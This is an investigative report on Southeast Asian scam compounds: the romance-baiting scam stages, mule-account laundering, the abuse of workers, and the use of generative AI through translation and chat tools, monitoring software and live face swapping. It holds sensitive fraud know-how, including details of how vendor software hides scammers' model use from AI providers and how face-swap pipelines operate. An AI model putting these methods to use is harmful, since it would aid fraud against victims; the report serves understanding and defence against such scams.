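# Generative AI in Southeast Asian scam compounds, and how banks, phone companies and AI providers respond

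## How a scam compound works

A scam compound is a guarded site, often with dormitories, where many workers commit online fraud for a criminal group. Most known compounds are in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, and others have operated in the Philippines. According to *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), credible estimates put the workforce at at least 300,000 people from 66 countries. Recruiters deceived most of these workers about the job or the conditions.

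The compounds grew out of the region's gambling business. When Covid-19 closed borders, casinos and hotels lost their customers, and the crime syndicates behind them filled the buildings with trafficked workers and turned to fraud. *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking* (Andriyanto, Fioroni and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Asia-Pacific Group on Money Laundering, an intergovernmental body, describes this history. The workers now commit many kinds of fraud, from fake job offers to calls impersonating the police. The best known is the romance-baiting scam, in which the scammer builds affection or friendship with the victim over weeks and then leads them into a fake investment. Police and newspapers often call it "pig butchering".

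Generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or video on request, has been part of daily work in the compounds since about 2024. Banks, phone companies, regulators and AI providers have begun to respond, and what each can do depends on how the fraud works.

### From a wrong number to a fake trading platform

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of how the scam proceeds. It draws on interviews with 145 compound insiders, of whom 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The paper divides the scam into three stages called Hook, Line and Sinker.

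The Hook is the first contact. A worker sends texts that seem meant for someone else, or writes from a dating profile under a bought identity. If someone answers, the worker starts a friendly chat to gather personal information. A Malaysian survivor of a compound in Myawaddy, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, said workers had to find out a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to go on. Workers drop people who have little money, rarely answer or keep doubting them. They coax the rest onto an encrypted messaging app, where the original dating site or social network can't monitor the conversation.

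The Line takes weeks or months. The worker writes every day, takes up the target's interests and tells a life story that someone else wrote. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (Wu, 2026) describes a 24-page story that lay on a desk at O'Smach, a Cambodian compound that Thailand's army seized in December 2025. Its heroine, Mila, had made a lot of money trading gold options and had lost her husband to leukaemia when their daughter was a baby. The script also gave her childhood memories of other girls bullying her and her parents sending her to live with an uncle in South Africa. The character is rich so that she seems to have no reason to want the target's money. The worker brings up investment gradually, as advice.

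Video calls are rare. When one is unavoidable, the worker may use face swapping, which replaces the worker's face with another person's in live video, or bring in a stand-in. Good stand-ins are expensive. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) cites an advertisement for a "model" in Pakistan, working from nine at night to nine in the morning for $4,000 to $5,000 a month.

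Once the target trusts the persona, the worker passes the conversation to a senior specialist, and the Sinker begins. The specialist steers the victim to a trading platform that the syndicate controls. One survivor had heard that a copy of such a site cost a little over $200. The first deposits appear to grow, and the victim can often withdraw some of the gains in real money. The specialist then presses for larger investments with more urgency. When the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, the platform shows a fee, a frozen account or a system error, and this continues until the victim has nothing left or gives up. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

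Police records from Bangladesh show how an early payout can lead a victim to send much more. In a related fraud in February 2025, which promised profits for watching advertisements, the victim sent a trial payment of about $90 and quickly got about $127 back. Within days the victim had paid some $17,000, and refused to pay more only when the gang asked for another $20,000 to release the money. Some victims later hear from a "recovery agent" who claims to have found their money and wants a fee in advance. Andriyanto and colleagues report that these agents also work for the compounds.

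### Where the money goes

The victim makes these transfers personally. Although the victim has been deceived, each transfer is an authorised payment, unlike one made by a thief. Much of a bank's security is designed to catch thieves by checking for a strange device, a wrong password, or a missing one-time password, the short code that confirms a login or payment. In a romance-baiting scam, the customer logs in from their own phone and enters the correct code, so these warning signs are absent.

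The money often goes into a mule account, a bank account that someone has rented out, sold or opened under a false identity, and that is used to receive stolen money and pass it on. Andriyanto and colleagues describe a network of 312 such accounts in the Indian state of Punjab that took in about $1.4 million during 2024, mostly from task and investment scams. Recruiters had found several of the account holders in drug rehabilitation centres and poor neighbourhoods. Handlers in Cambodia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia used the messaging app Telegram to instruct intermediaries in India, who dealt with the people running the accounts, so the handlers and account operators never spoke to each other. Each operator ran eight to twelve accounts at a time and moved money out within 10 to 20 minutes after it arrived. Another Punjab gang couriered the SIM cards and debit cards needed to control accounts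 to Manila, hidden in the seams of T-shirts.

The Punjab money went from the mule accounts to cryptocurrency exchanges. Launderers favour USDT, a cryptocurrency whose value tracks the dollar. They pass it through a string of wallets, sell it through brokers who trade outside the exchanges, and turn the proceeds into bank deposits, property or money for the next scam. Some victims buy the cryptocurrency themselves. In a case from Taiwan, a group based in Myanmar persuaded its targets to buy it on legitimate exchanges and send it to the group's fake platform. This method needs no mule account, and the victim's bank sees only a customer paying an exchange.

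Investigations tend to start late because victims do not complain while they still believe in the platform, and by the time they stop believing, the money has been gone for weeks. Among the 17 governments that answered the survey by Andriyanto and colleagues, 82% named victims' complaints as a source of investigations and 59% named the suspicious transaction reports that banks must file. Fewer than 30% had ever received such a report about a compound itself.

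### Who does the work

A compound is run much like a business park. Its managers provide offices, food, lodging and protection from the local authorities to several "companies", each with divisions for particular scams. Gressel and colleagues worked out the structure of one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, from insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and staffing data confirmed by personnel officers. They found that 87% of the staff did Hook and Line work. The other 13%, roughly 40 people, handled the Sinker, money laundering, technology and management.

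The researchers apply the figure to scam labour in general in their abstract, which is a stretch because it comes from one division. The split between chat workers and senior specialists looks better supported, because all 145 insiders described the specialists taking over for the Sinker. Most of the workforce therefore only chats, following scripts and playbooks. The playbooks are meant to let newcomers without experience start quickly. One survivor recalled copying and pasting prepared dialogue after lessons in personality types and in giving targets "emotional value".

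Most workers come for what they believe is a proper job. In 2024 seven people from the Mandalay region of Myanmar accepted customer-service jobs in Cambodia that a recruiter had offered over Telegram, at $800 a month with free meals. Traffickers took them instead to an online scam operation in Bavet, on the Vietnamese border. They worked unpaid for about three months, approaching strangers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Line and passing promising targets to someone else.

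Debt keeps workers in the compounds as much as walls do, and it starts early. Indian officials debriefed 15 citizens who had returned from compounds, and all had paid recruitment fees equivalent to $560 to $784. The compound then adds charges for lodging and training, and one insider told Gressel and colleagues of a bill for "breathing seaside air". OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors, and none had received their full promised salary. A Bangladeshi man had to sign an 18-month contract requiring him to earn the company $200,000, and a Thai worker had a target of $9,500 a day.

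Workers who miss their targets pay fines, which deepen their debt, or suffer violence. Survivors told OHCHR of being beaten in front of the morning assembly, kept in dark rooms for days and immersed in water tanks for hours. Managers also sell workers on to harsher compounds. Compounds charge workers to leave. One man paid more than $3,000 to settle his "bill". Ransom demands have reached $100,000, and traffickers torture captives on video calls while their families watch. Some compounds will release a worker without payment if he or she lures in two more people.

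Survivors who are safe enough to talk and whom charities can reach are not a random sample of the workforce, but accounts gathered separately by different people share the same features. For *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions*, Mahtani (2026) interviewed more than two dozen migrants from Indonesia, Uganda, Ghana and Sierra Leone, who described false job offers, captivity and quotas. One said his captors had given him electric shocks for missing his quota. Some workers come knowing what the job is, and Le reports that recruiters now fill more posts with willing applicants. OHCHR says most of these workers did not expect captivity or torture, and that under international law consent does not count where a trafficker has used deception or force.

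### How much victims lose

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. In July 2026 it estimated the losses for 2025 at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, according to *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026). The later estimate also covers Australia and New Zealand.

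*Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in Tabla, reports losses "at least tripling" over the two years. The ranges do not support that, because the bottom of the 2025 range is only 2.4 times the top of the 2023 range. The two estimates also cover different areas, so they do not give a growth rate. The added countries probably explain only part of the gap, since the largest reported losses of the past two years were in China, South Korea and Taiwan, which both estimates cover. It is hard to say how much of the rest is new fraud, because neither news account explains how UNODC arrived at its range.

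Both estimates count what people in a region lost, so they leave out Americans defrauded by workers at O'Smach. Wu cites FBI data that put American losses to scams in 2025 at nearly $21 billion. UNODC estimated the compounds' profits rather than victims' losses, and Fortune reported its figure in April 2025 as just under $40 billion a year for hundreds of industrial-scale centres.

### Raids and relocation

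Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Many are in border districts and special economic zones, where rules are loose and there are few police. Survivors told OHCHR that operators learned of raids in advance. The largest compounds are the size of towns. Thai officers who showed Wu around O'Smach counted 157 buildings, including 29 offices for scam companies, and estimated that at least 10,000 people had lived there.

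Pressure on these sites grew sharply in 2025. That February, about 7,000 people left compounds along the Thai-Myanmar border in just over two weeks. In October, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, a large compound near Myawaddy, and workers fled across the border river into Thailand. The same month, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Prince Holding Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. American prosecutors indicted its chairman, Chen Zhi, accusing him of directing forced-labour compounds, and seized 127,000 bitcoins worth $14 billion. Cambodia arrested Chen and in January 2026 sent him to China, where he was born. His lawyers deny wrongdoing.

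Cambodia began its own crackdown in July 2025. In late August 2026 Chhay Sinarith, the minister in charge, told foreign diplomats that no online scam compounds remained in the country. The government says it investigated 793 suspected locations, raided 624 and detained nearly 30,000 suspects, according to *Cambodia says no online scam compounds remain, experts skeptical* (2026), a Reuters story published by DVB.

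Two months earlier, Amnesty International had counted 86 scam sites in Cambodia and found that the government had intervened at only 24, according to Reuters' *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). Raids continued over the summer, so this count does not refute the minister's claim about late August, but later evidence counts more strongly against it. Police in Phnom Penh raided scam centres again in September and showed journalists image-altering AI software, and recruiters were still advertising Cambodian jobs on Telegram channels in late October. The minister also conceded that gangs had moved into guesthouses, rented homes, vehicles and coffee shops. His claim may be roughly true of the big walled compounds, but it is false of the industry as a whole. In July, UNODC analyst Seong Jae Shin said that "none of the operations stopped," according to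 Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026).

The raids also put thousands of workers on the street. Cambodia charges foreigners $10 for every day they overstay a visa, and Mahtani found that the only shelter for trafficking victims was full. Amnesty International interviewed 73 survivors and judged that all of them were trafficking victims under the international definition, but the authorities had not recognised any of them as victims. Bosses recruit from the workers on the street because they already know how to run scams.

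Many operations have left the country. By May 2026, Sri Lankan police had arrested more than 1,000 foreigners that year on suspicion of cybercrime. In October, police in the Vietnamese province of Thanh Hoa charged 88 foreigners who had run romance scams from a rented hotel with equipment and data from Cambodia. Le also lists Timor-Leste, Pakistan, Georgia and Nigeria among the new locations. Starting an operation has become cheap because scripts, stolen data and money-laundering services are for sale on Telegram. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese anti-scam investigator, estimates that a 15-person operation there would cost less than $4,000 to start.

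### Where AI can enter, and where a defender can act

A 15-person team can chat with as many targets as a division of 300 only if software does some of the work. A language model, an AI system that writes, translates and converses in text, can polish a clumsy message, draft the next reply or invent a backstory like Mila's. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT. Translation lets workers target people in countries whose languages none of them speak, but compounds still recruit speakers, and the July 2026 UNODC report found advertisements for staff who know German, Polish or Dutch.

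Scammers need a convincing face and voice when a doubtful target asks for a call. Besides swapping faces, they can use voice conversion, which changes a live speaker's voice into another while keeping the words and timing, so a man can speak as Mila. Voice cloning generates speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. Managers could also use AI to monitor their own staff, since the software that carries every chat can count messages and check them against the playbook.

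AI providers and phone companies see different stages of a scam, and neither sees all of it. An AI provider sees what a worker types into a chatbot, or what another company's software sends through an API, which lets outside programs use a model. It can close the account, but it can't see the victim or the payment. A phone company carries the first text and any ordinary calls, and can block numbers or restrict SIM cards, but it can't follow the conversation once the target moves to an encrypted app. Thailand has targeted the compounds directly by cutting electricity, internet and fuel to sites across its border.

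The victim's bank becomes involved at the Sinker, when it can delay a transfer or question the customer, who by then may have spent two months learning to trust the scammer. The bank that holds the receiving account can refuse to open it, or freeze it later, without having to persuade anyone. In the Punjab network, though, it would have had only 10 to 20 minutes to freeze the money. Acting quickly can save most of what was stolen. In July 2024 a commodity firm lost $42.3 million to a fake supplier, Singapore's police quickly alerted their counterparts in Timor-Leste, and the authorities there held back $39 million of the money. In the Punjab case, police froze all 312 accounts after the money had moved on, and recovered about $12,000 in cash.

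## Translation and reply software sold to compounds

Software companies sell programs that put translation, suggested replies and customer records in the same window as a compound worker's chats. The programs send the text to an AI model in the background, so the worker can use a language model without opening ChatGPT. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two such product families for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that researches security and organised crime. Scammers in the Philippines had used the 007TG suite, and KT Smart Translation was found in Myanmar. Di Girolamo worked with a reporter from the Associated Press, which ran its own investigation with the American documentary series FRONTLINE. Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes a man whose captors made him chat through KT.

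Both vendors advertised their products as *chuhai* software. The word means "go overseas", and Chinese entrepreneurs use such programs to find customers abroad.

### The 007TG suite

007TG began in 2017 and had branches in eight countries by late 2025. Its catalogue listed 13 products, some made by affiliates. Several supplied what a mass marketer or scammer needs before sending messages, such as phone numbers for registering accounts, virtual payment cards and internet connections that hide the user's location. Others sent messages in bulk. Di Girolamo looked closely at SCRM Champion and CloudSeven, the two products he could get the most data on.

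SCRM probably stands for "social customer relationship management", an ordinary kind of business software. SCRM Champion gathers accounts on 15 platforms, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook Messenger, into one dashboard, where a worker who plays several invented people can switch between them. An AI assistant writes automatic replies and suggests what to send next. The assistant uses OpenAI's models through OpenAI's API and also connects to Dify, a platform for building applications on language models. Dify lets a developer switch between models or feed the output of one into another.

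In 2024 an anonymous poster, apparently connected to 007TG, advertised for a freelance engineer to build SCRM Champion. The program would translate text and voice messages through services "such as ChatGPT, Google, DeepL, Microsoft, iFlytek, Youdao", and translate the words in images with one click. It would also offer reverse translation, which probably means turning a translated message back into the original language to check it. Users would be able to send a text to "customer service" for checking before the target saw it.

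The poster also wanted a system for managing leads (potential customers). It would log new conversations and friend requests, trace cases where the target had made contact first, show whether another user in the same network had already talked to that person, and let users share and export leads. SCRM Champion later advertised automatic transfers and follow-ups. These functions suit a compound, where a chat worker passes a trusting target to a senior specialist and two fake female profiles should not approach the same man, but they suit a sales department equally well. The advertisement lists what the company wanted to buy, and the finished program may have lacked some of these features.

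### KT's translators and chatbots

The main product of Kongtian Intelligent Customer Acquisition (KT) is KT Smart Translation, which works with 14 platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and the Vietnamese messaging app Zalo. Users log in to their accounts and chat through KT. It translates using Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and South Korea's Papago, which together cover more than 100 languages. One worker can chat with several people in different languages at once. KT also records the chats, and a supervisor can have them translated into Chinese at any time.

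Four chatbots open beside the conversation. The most useful to a scammer is a role-play assistant that, by its own account, runs on GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. The user gives it background knowledge about a profession, which it stores and uses to suggest replies. Di Girolamo concludes that people with little schooling could use it to pose as experts. For example, a scammer playing a character like Mila, who supposedly grew rich on gold options, can use it to answer questions about them. A second GPT-4 chatbot searches the web, a third runs on Google's Gemini, and the fourth takes reports of software faults.

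All four chatbots seem to reply in Chinese by default, even to questions in other languages, and the role-play assistant's built-in instructions are in Chinese. Di Girolamo infers that KT expects mostly Chinese-speaking users. The program's menus suggest a more mixed workforce. They are available in Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Nepali, Sinhala, Amharic, Oromo and Mizo, a language spoken in north-east India near the Myanmar border. KT's web page about the menus has a title that translates as "Support From Employees in Many Countries". The menus may be the best evidence within the product of who its customers are, since a Chinese exporter would rarely need Oromo or Mizo. Chinese defaults combined with these menus are consistent with a workplace where foreigners do the chatting and Chinese speakers supervise them.

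### The route of one message

Suppose a worker uses KT to chat on WhatsApp with a house painter in Germany. The worker writes in English, and the painter reads only German. C4ADS did not record live traffic, so the message route below is inferred from how the program is built.

| Step | Company whose service handles the text | What that company can see |
|---|---|---|
| The worker asks the role-play assistant for a reply | OpenAI, if the assistant does run on GPT-4 | The stored character, the question and any lines of the chat that KT includes |
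| KT turns the English message into German | Google, DeepL, OpenAI or Papago | One short text and the account that sent it |
| The German message goes to the painter | WhatsApp | Both accounts and the time, but not the words, which WhatsApp encrypts |
| KT turns the painter's reply into English | Google, DeepL, OpenAI or Papago | Another short text |
| A supervisor reads the chat in Chinese | Google, DeepL, OpenAI or Papago | As much of the chat as KT sends at once |

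A translation service may receive only "Did you sleep well?", which a spouse or a scammer could write. The supervisor's Chinese copy could reveal more, because if KT sends a long chat log in one piece, the service receives the life story, the affection and the first hints about investment together.

How much the AI provider can learn also depends on whose account the requests come from. If KT's makers pay for the connection, all their customers' messages go through one account, and the provider knows the vendor but not the compound. If each customer has its own account, the provider can at least compare that customer's messages with one another. Di Girolamo did not establish which arrangement KT used.

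OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) reports that the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, apparently run from Cambodia, that translated and generated short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. Those scammers used ChatGPT through their own accounts. When scammers use a vendor's software instead, the vendor can mix their texts with those of ordinary shopkeepers.

Only the vendor could see the whole conversation, because everything passes through its program in readable form. Di Girolamo could examine only the part of the program that runs on the user's computer, so it is unknown whether KT sent copies to its own servers.

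### One worker's month

Traffickers held Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from Kerala in southern India, at Tai Chang, a compound in eastern Myanmar. The territory is controlled by the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, an armed group that the US Treasury sanctioned in November 2025 for supporting scam centres. For about a month Koorimannil had to use KT to pose as women, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms linked to AI.

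A scam compound worker told the Associated Press that on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, using dozens of fake profiles, while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. One of his characters was Ella, a 28-year-old from Singapore. His instructions gave him four days to make each target fall in love. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month, including a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina.

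Reaching 50,000 people in 30 days means reaching about 1,670 a day. People in the compounds usually work 12 to 16 hours a day, according to Fortune (2025), so Koorimannil would have had to reach 104 to 139 new people an hour, or one every 26 to 35 seconds without a break. Nobody could do that by hand while also keeping up 100 conversations. Most of the 50,000 probably just received an opening message, and software probably sent many of those in bulk.

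Far fewer people must have talked to him. If he handled 100 chats at a time and spent the full four days on each person, he got through about 750 people in the month, or 1.5% of the 50,000 he targeted. If all 100 were new every day, the total was 3,000, or 6%. He said "more than 100", so both totals could be somewhat higher, but they would still be far below 50,000.

The Associated Press calls all 50,000 people "victims" in the sense that someone tried to deceive them, but the count doesn't show how many sent money. Koorimannil probably got few people to pay, since he says his employers beat him for poor results. *Global Scams Technology Photo Essay* (Associated Press, 2026) shows him holding up a photograph of his injuries. He eventually paid 500,000 rupees, about $5,300, for his release.

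The figures also show why compounds want this software. A worker handling a hundred chats in a 12- to 16-hour day has seven to ten minutes per person to read the messages, remember the persona and reply. Working in a dozen languages at that speed would be impossible without machine translation. Four days is much shorter than the weeks or months that survivors usually describe. It may have been a deadline for the first signs of affection, after which the chats continued more slowly or went to someone else.

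### Software that watches the workers

The same programs let managers monitor the people who use them. CloudSeven, the second 007TG product that Di Girolamo examined, does little besides monitoring. Its website advertised remote viewing of employees' desktops, random screenshots, and logs of working hours and commuting time. The program then used AI to report on each employee's behavior.

Di Girolamo found that CloudSeven's code connected to more than 20 AI models and providers from the United States, China and France, including OpenAI, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Customers could choose a particular version, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude 3 Opus, and switch to another company's model if they lost access to one. Some of these models, including Llama and Qwen, have versions that anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer cannot cut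 off access by closing an account.

The claim that CloudSeven uses AI to analyse workers' behaviour rests on the vendor's own advertising. The monitoring runs in a separate file, and Di Girolamo could not determine which models, if any, that file uses. A connection to a model in the code shows only that the program can call that model. Developers often build on ready-made packages that include connections to many providers, and a customer may never use most of them.

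SCRM Champion advertised closer monitoring of the chats. It offered conversation recording, performance reports and sentiment analysis, which estimates the emotion in a text, to track how a target's feelings changed. The opening summary of *Deceptive by Design* attributes this feature to CloudSeven, but the later chapters and the vendor's page they cite attribute it to SCRM Champion. Di Girolamo thinks managers could use it to judge whether a worker is winning a target over and likely to meet a quota. This is a reasonable guess about a product its makers described as a customer-service tool.

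Koorimannil's account is the best evidence of surveillance inside a compound. KT monitored his performance, and his employers beat him when it was poor, though it is not clear that anything KT recorded led to a particular beating. Managers were reading workers' chats long before they had language models, but translation now lets a Chinese-speaking supervisor read what a worker wrote in Turkish or Georgian an hour earlier. A captive who might once have warned a target in a language the bosses did not know now has to assume that they can read it.

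One CloudSeven feature concerns commuting time, which matters little in a compound where staff sleep on site, so the designers were probably thinking of ordinary offices too.

### How the investigators knew

C4ADS began by interviewing scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, who named the tools they used. According to Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, the FRONTLINE investigation as a whole drew on tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photos from scam centres and on interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries. The investigation also traced the compounds' internet traffic to Starlink and other carriers.

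Di Girolamo then downloaded KT and CloudSeven and unpacked the file that holds the code running on the user's computer. He could not do this with SCRM Champion, whose makers had encrypted its code, but its help pages listed the APIs it called. He also used the vendors' websites, archived copies of pages they had deleted, domain registrations and the job advertisement.

SCRM Champion's makers named OpenAI in their own documentation, which is strong evidence of a connection, though Di Girolamo could not tell which OpenAI model the software used or whether Dify called models from other companies. The evidence that KT's role-play and search assistants run on GPT-4 is weaker, because it comes from their answers when he asked them in a trial version. Chatbots often misidentify the model they run on, partly because their training data includes text from other chatbots, and a vendor can also instruct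 a chatbot to name a better-known model.

Payments can also link a vendor's customers to fraud. KT accepted payment over Tron, a cryptocurrency network, and 007TG's customers bought its products through BitSky, an affiliated social platform for cryptocurrency users. Transfers on networks like Tron are public, so an analyst who knows a vendor's wallet can see which wallets paid it and compare them with wallets already tied to fraud. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, did this for the Associated Press and found that scammers who had bought the two vendors' tools took in tens of millions of dollars.

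The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) reports that wallet records linked 007TG to at least four known scam networks, which together received at least $75 million. The transactions ran from April 2024 to December 2025. The entry warns that nobody can tell how much of this money 007TG helped to bring in. A gang could have bought the software for one team and earned most of its income with another.

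The tracing is good evidence that scammers paid for the suite, but weak evidence of how common it was. $75 million over 21 months is about $43 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the UN's estimate of the compounds' yearly profits. The $75 million is a minimum from a few identified networks, so the true share could be far larger. Neither investigation counted how many compounds or workers used either product.

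There is also no measure of how much more money the software brings in. Di Girolamo notes that reported fraud losses in the United States rose from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024. These figures cover every kind of fraud and start before ChatGPT existed, so they can't be used to separate the effect of AI from the growth of the compounds.

### The shutdown of 007TG

In December 2025, when the C4ADS investigation was almost finished, 007TG announced that hackers had broken into its servers and that it could not restore them. It closed all its operations, removing its websites and at least 13 Telegram channels. HiSeven, a Singapore marketing company that C4ADS believes was the public face of 007TG, began taking down its own sites the same month.

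C4ADS could not confirm the reason. Hacking is plausible, because 007TG had hostile rivals. Chinese authorities had recently seized the website of a similar program, Haiwang SCRM, and published its logs. The logs showed that the people behind Haiwang had access to SCRM Champion's administration page and had probably tried to knock the service offline by flooding it with traffic. 007TG also had reason to fear the police, because the authorities had announced that a criminal group built Haiwang and had probably broken Chinese laws on fraud and computer crime. At about the same time, Tudou Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace where scammers bought services, stopped almost all its public trade. C4ADS found no proof that Tudou and 007TG were directly linked, although their names look related.

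The closure may not have disrupted the compounds much, because many companies sell similar programs and a compound can buy another. After the closure, web pages that had advertised 007TG and SCRM Champion sent visitors to Haiwang's address, which by then showed only the authorities' notice. C4ADS reported no similar shutdown at KT.

### Lawful uses, and who is responsible

The software has legitimate and illegitimate uses, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* (2026). For example, a Chinese furniture maker with customers in Brazil may want one inbox, automatic translation and a record of who has spoken to whom. HiSeven signed a memorandum with Alibaba Cloud in 2024, and Alibaba Cloud's online marketplace listed both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven, where an ordinary business could have found them.

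C4ADS argues that the vendors sought criminal customers. They advertised heavily on Telegram, took cryptocurrency and offered features that hide the user's identity. The opening summary of *Deceptive by Design* states that these networks "target criminals", while the version that C4ADS (2026) published on its website says they "likely target criminals". The cautious wording is better, since honest sellers also use Telegram and cryptocurrency.

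The case against KT is stronger than the case against 007TG. KT's advertising names a Singaporean company as its operator, but Singapore's business register has no such company. C4ADS found at least six copies of KT's website. Their testimonials used photographs taken from LinkedIn, and the same face appeared under different names on different copies. The program's file properties listed the maker of a free programming tool as the developer. KT's developers may have forgotten to change the default entry, or they may have been hiding their identity. This evidence and the program's menus in Oromo and Mizo make KT look like a product made for compounds.

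A court would need to establish what the vendors knew. According to Di Girolamo, prosecutors in the United States and Britain charge the fraud itself, and the liability of those who supply the tools is unclear. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, but it does not expressly cover a translation program used by scammers. China has proposed a law aimed at companies that supply infrastructure for online crime. C4ADS wants police forces to adopt formal criteria for judging whether a software vendor knowingly supports scams.

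The AI providers are further removed from the compounds, and the Associated Press found no evidence that they had broken any law. OpenAI and Google both told the agency that they have strong programmes to stop scammers from abusing their products. OpenAI also used the agency's information to identify and ban three accounts that had supported online scams. Three accounts are few, given that one worker targeted tens of thousands of people in a month, but the effect of the bans depends more on who held the accounts. Banning a software vendor's account could interrupt the work of hundreds of people until the vendor switched to another model, while banning an individual scammer's account would hardly affect a compound.

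Critics say the companies could do much more but have no financial reason to. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State University, told the Associated Press that "right now the cost of facilitating scamming is zero." Among the companies in the investigation, his criticism applies least to the translation services, which may receive only scattered, innocent sentences. C4ADS suggests that translation services track the volume and origin of requests, and that AI developers check the identity of API customers. Origin alone would be a weak clue, since 007TG sold tools to disguise it. Volume is harder to hide, but a vendor that serves lawful exporters as well as compounds would also send a lot of text.

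## Face swapping and voice changing on live calls

A man held in a compound in Myanmar could pose as Ella, a 28-year-old from Singapore, in text messages but not on camera. This made video calls the weak point of the scam, because someone who always claims to have a broken camera eventually looks suspicious. When messaging, scammers have time to consult a script, run a translation or ask a supervisor. On a call, they need a face that matches the photographs, a voice that fits the face and an answer within a second or two, in a language both people speak.

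A successful video call also helps the scammer more than any message, because targets treat it as proof that the person is real. CTV News' *Deepfake romance scam raked in US$46 million from men across Asia* describes men from Taiwan, Singapore and India who took video calls as confirmation that their new love was real. Hong Kong police arrested more than two dozen people and said the ring behind the scam had used deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice.

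### Hired faces

The simplest way for a compound to handle video calls is to hire someone to appear on camera. Recruiters call these people "models", or "AI models" if software will change their faces during the call. *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026), an article by the security software company Malwarebytes, explains that chat workers seldom do this job themselves because few captives could charm a stranger on video after a long shift under threat of beatings.

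Recruitment advertisements for models describe about 100 live video calls a day. In a 12-hour shift without a break, that leaves seven minutes per call, so most calls can hardly be more than a greeting and a promise to write later. Insiders' accounts that video calls are rare can also be true, because one model can serve many chatters. In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues reconstructed, about 260 people chatted with targets. If each of them needed a call once every two or three days, one model would be fully booked, but nearly all the targets would still have seen only text and photographs.

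Human models are expensive to hire. Humanity Research Consultancy, a group that investigates trafficking, found a pitch from a 24-year-old from Uzbekistan who called herself Angel. She said she spoke four languages, had a year's experience as an AI model and wanted $7,000 a month. Nobody has reported what she was paid. The Pakistani advertisement that Le found offered less than she asked for.

Face swapping lets a compound get more work from such an expensive employee, because one woman can play Mila in the morning and Ella in the evening. The compound can also hire her for her languages and manner, even if she looks nothing like the photographs the chat workers have been sending for weeks.

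### How a live face swap works

Video is a series of still pictures, usually 25 to 30 a second. Software that changes a face during a call has to alter each picture before the next one arrives, which gives it about 35 to 40 thousandths of a second.

The program first finds the face in each video frame. It marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, then cuts the face out and turns it upright. Before the call, a neural network converts photographs of the person being copied into a list of numbers called an identity code, which is nearly the same for any picture of that person, whatever the lighting or expression.

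A second network takes the cut-out face and the identity code and generates a new face with the live person's expression, gaze and head position but the other person's features. The program sharpens the new face, pastes it back into the picture and blends the edges. It then sends the picture to WhatsApp or Zoom as if it came from an ordinary camera, so the calling app needs no changes.

The method has weaknesses that a suspicious target can use. The program redraws only the face, so the hair, neck and skull shape are still those of the person on camera. When a hand passes in front of the face, the program has to work out which parts of the picture to leave unchanged. When the face is in profile, many of the points the program relies on disappear. Malwarebytes therefore advises people to ask a caller to turn sideways, touch their nose and wave their fingers in front of their face, but warns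 that the software is getting better at handling these movements.

### Haotian AI

The best documented of these programs is Haotian AI, which Chinese-speaking sellers offer over Telegram. The reporter Joseph Cox bought a copy for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, published in May 2026. ChongLuaDao, a Vietnamese anti-scam organisation, published a translation of the investigation as *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026).

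Cox, who spoke no Chinese and wrote to the sellers through Google Translate, spent weeks getting them to deal with him. The program needs a good gaming computer, and the sellers insisted on installing it themselves by remote control. 404 Media did not want them on its own machines, so Tom Cross, head of threat research at the security firm GetReal Security, lent a computer. He watched a technician switch off several of its protections, including the firewall, and finish the installation in minutes.

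The technician then gave a demonstration by video call. He appeared as the Hong Kong actor Andy Lau and later as a woman, and the fake face stayed in place when he covered his mouth and one eye with his hand. A year's use cost $1,998, and each custom face cost another $498. The sellers took payment in USDT, the cryptocurrency that launderers favour. Cox sent them selfies, and they had a custom face of him ready the same day.

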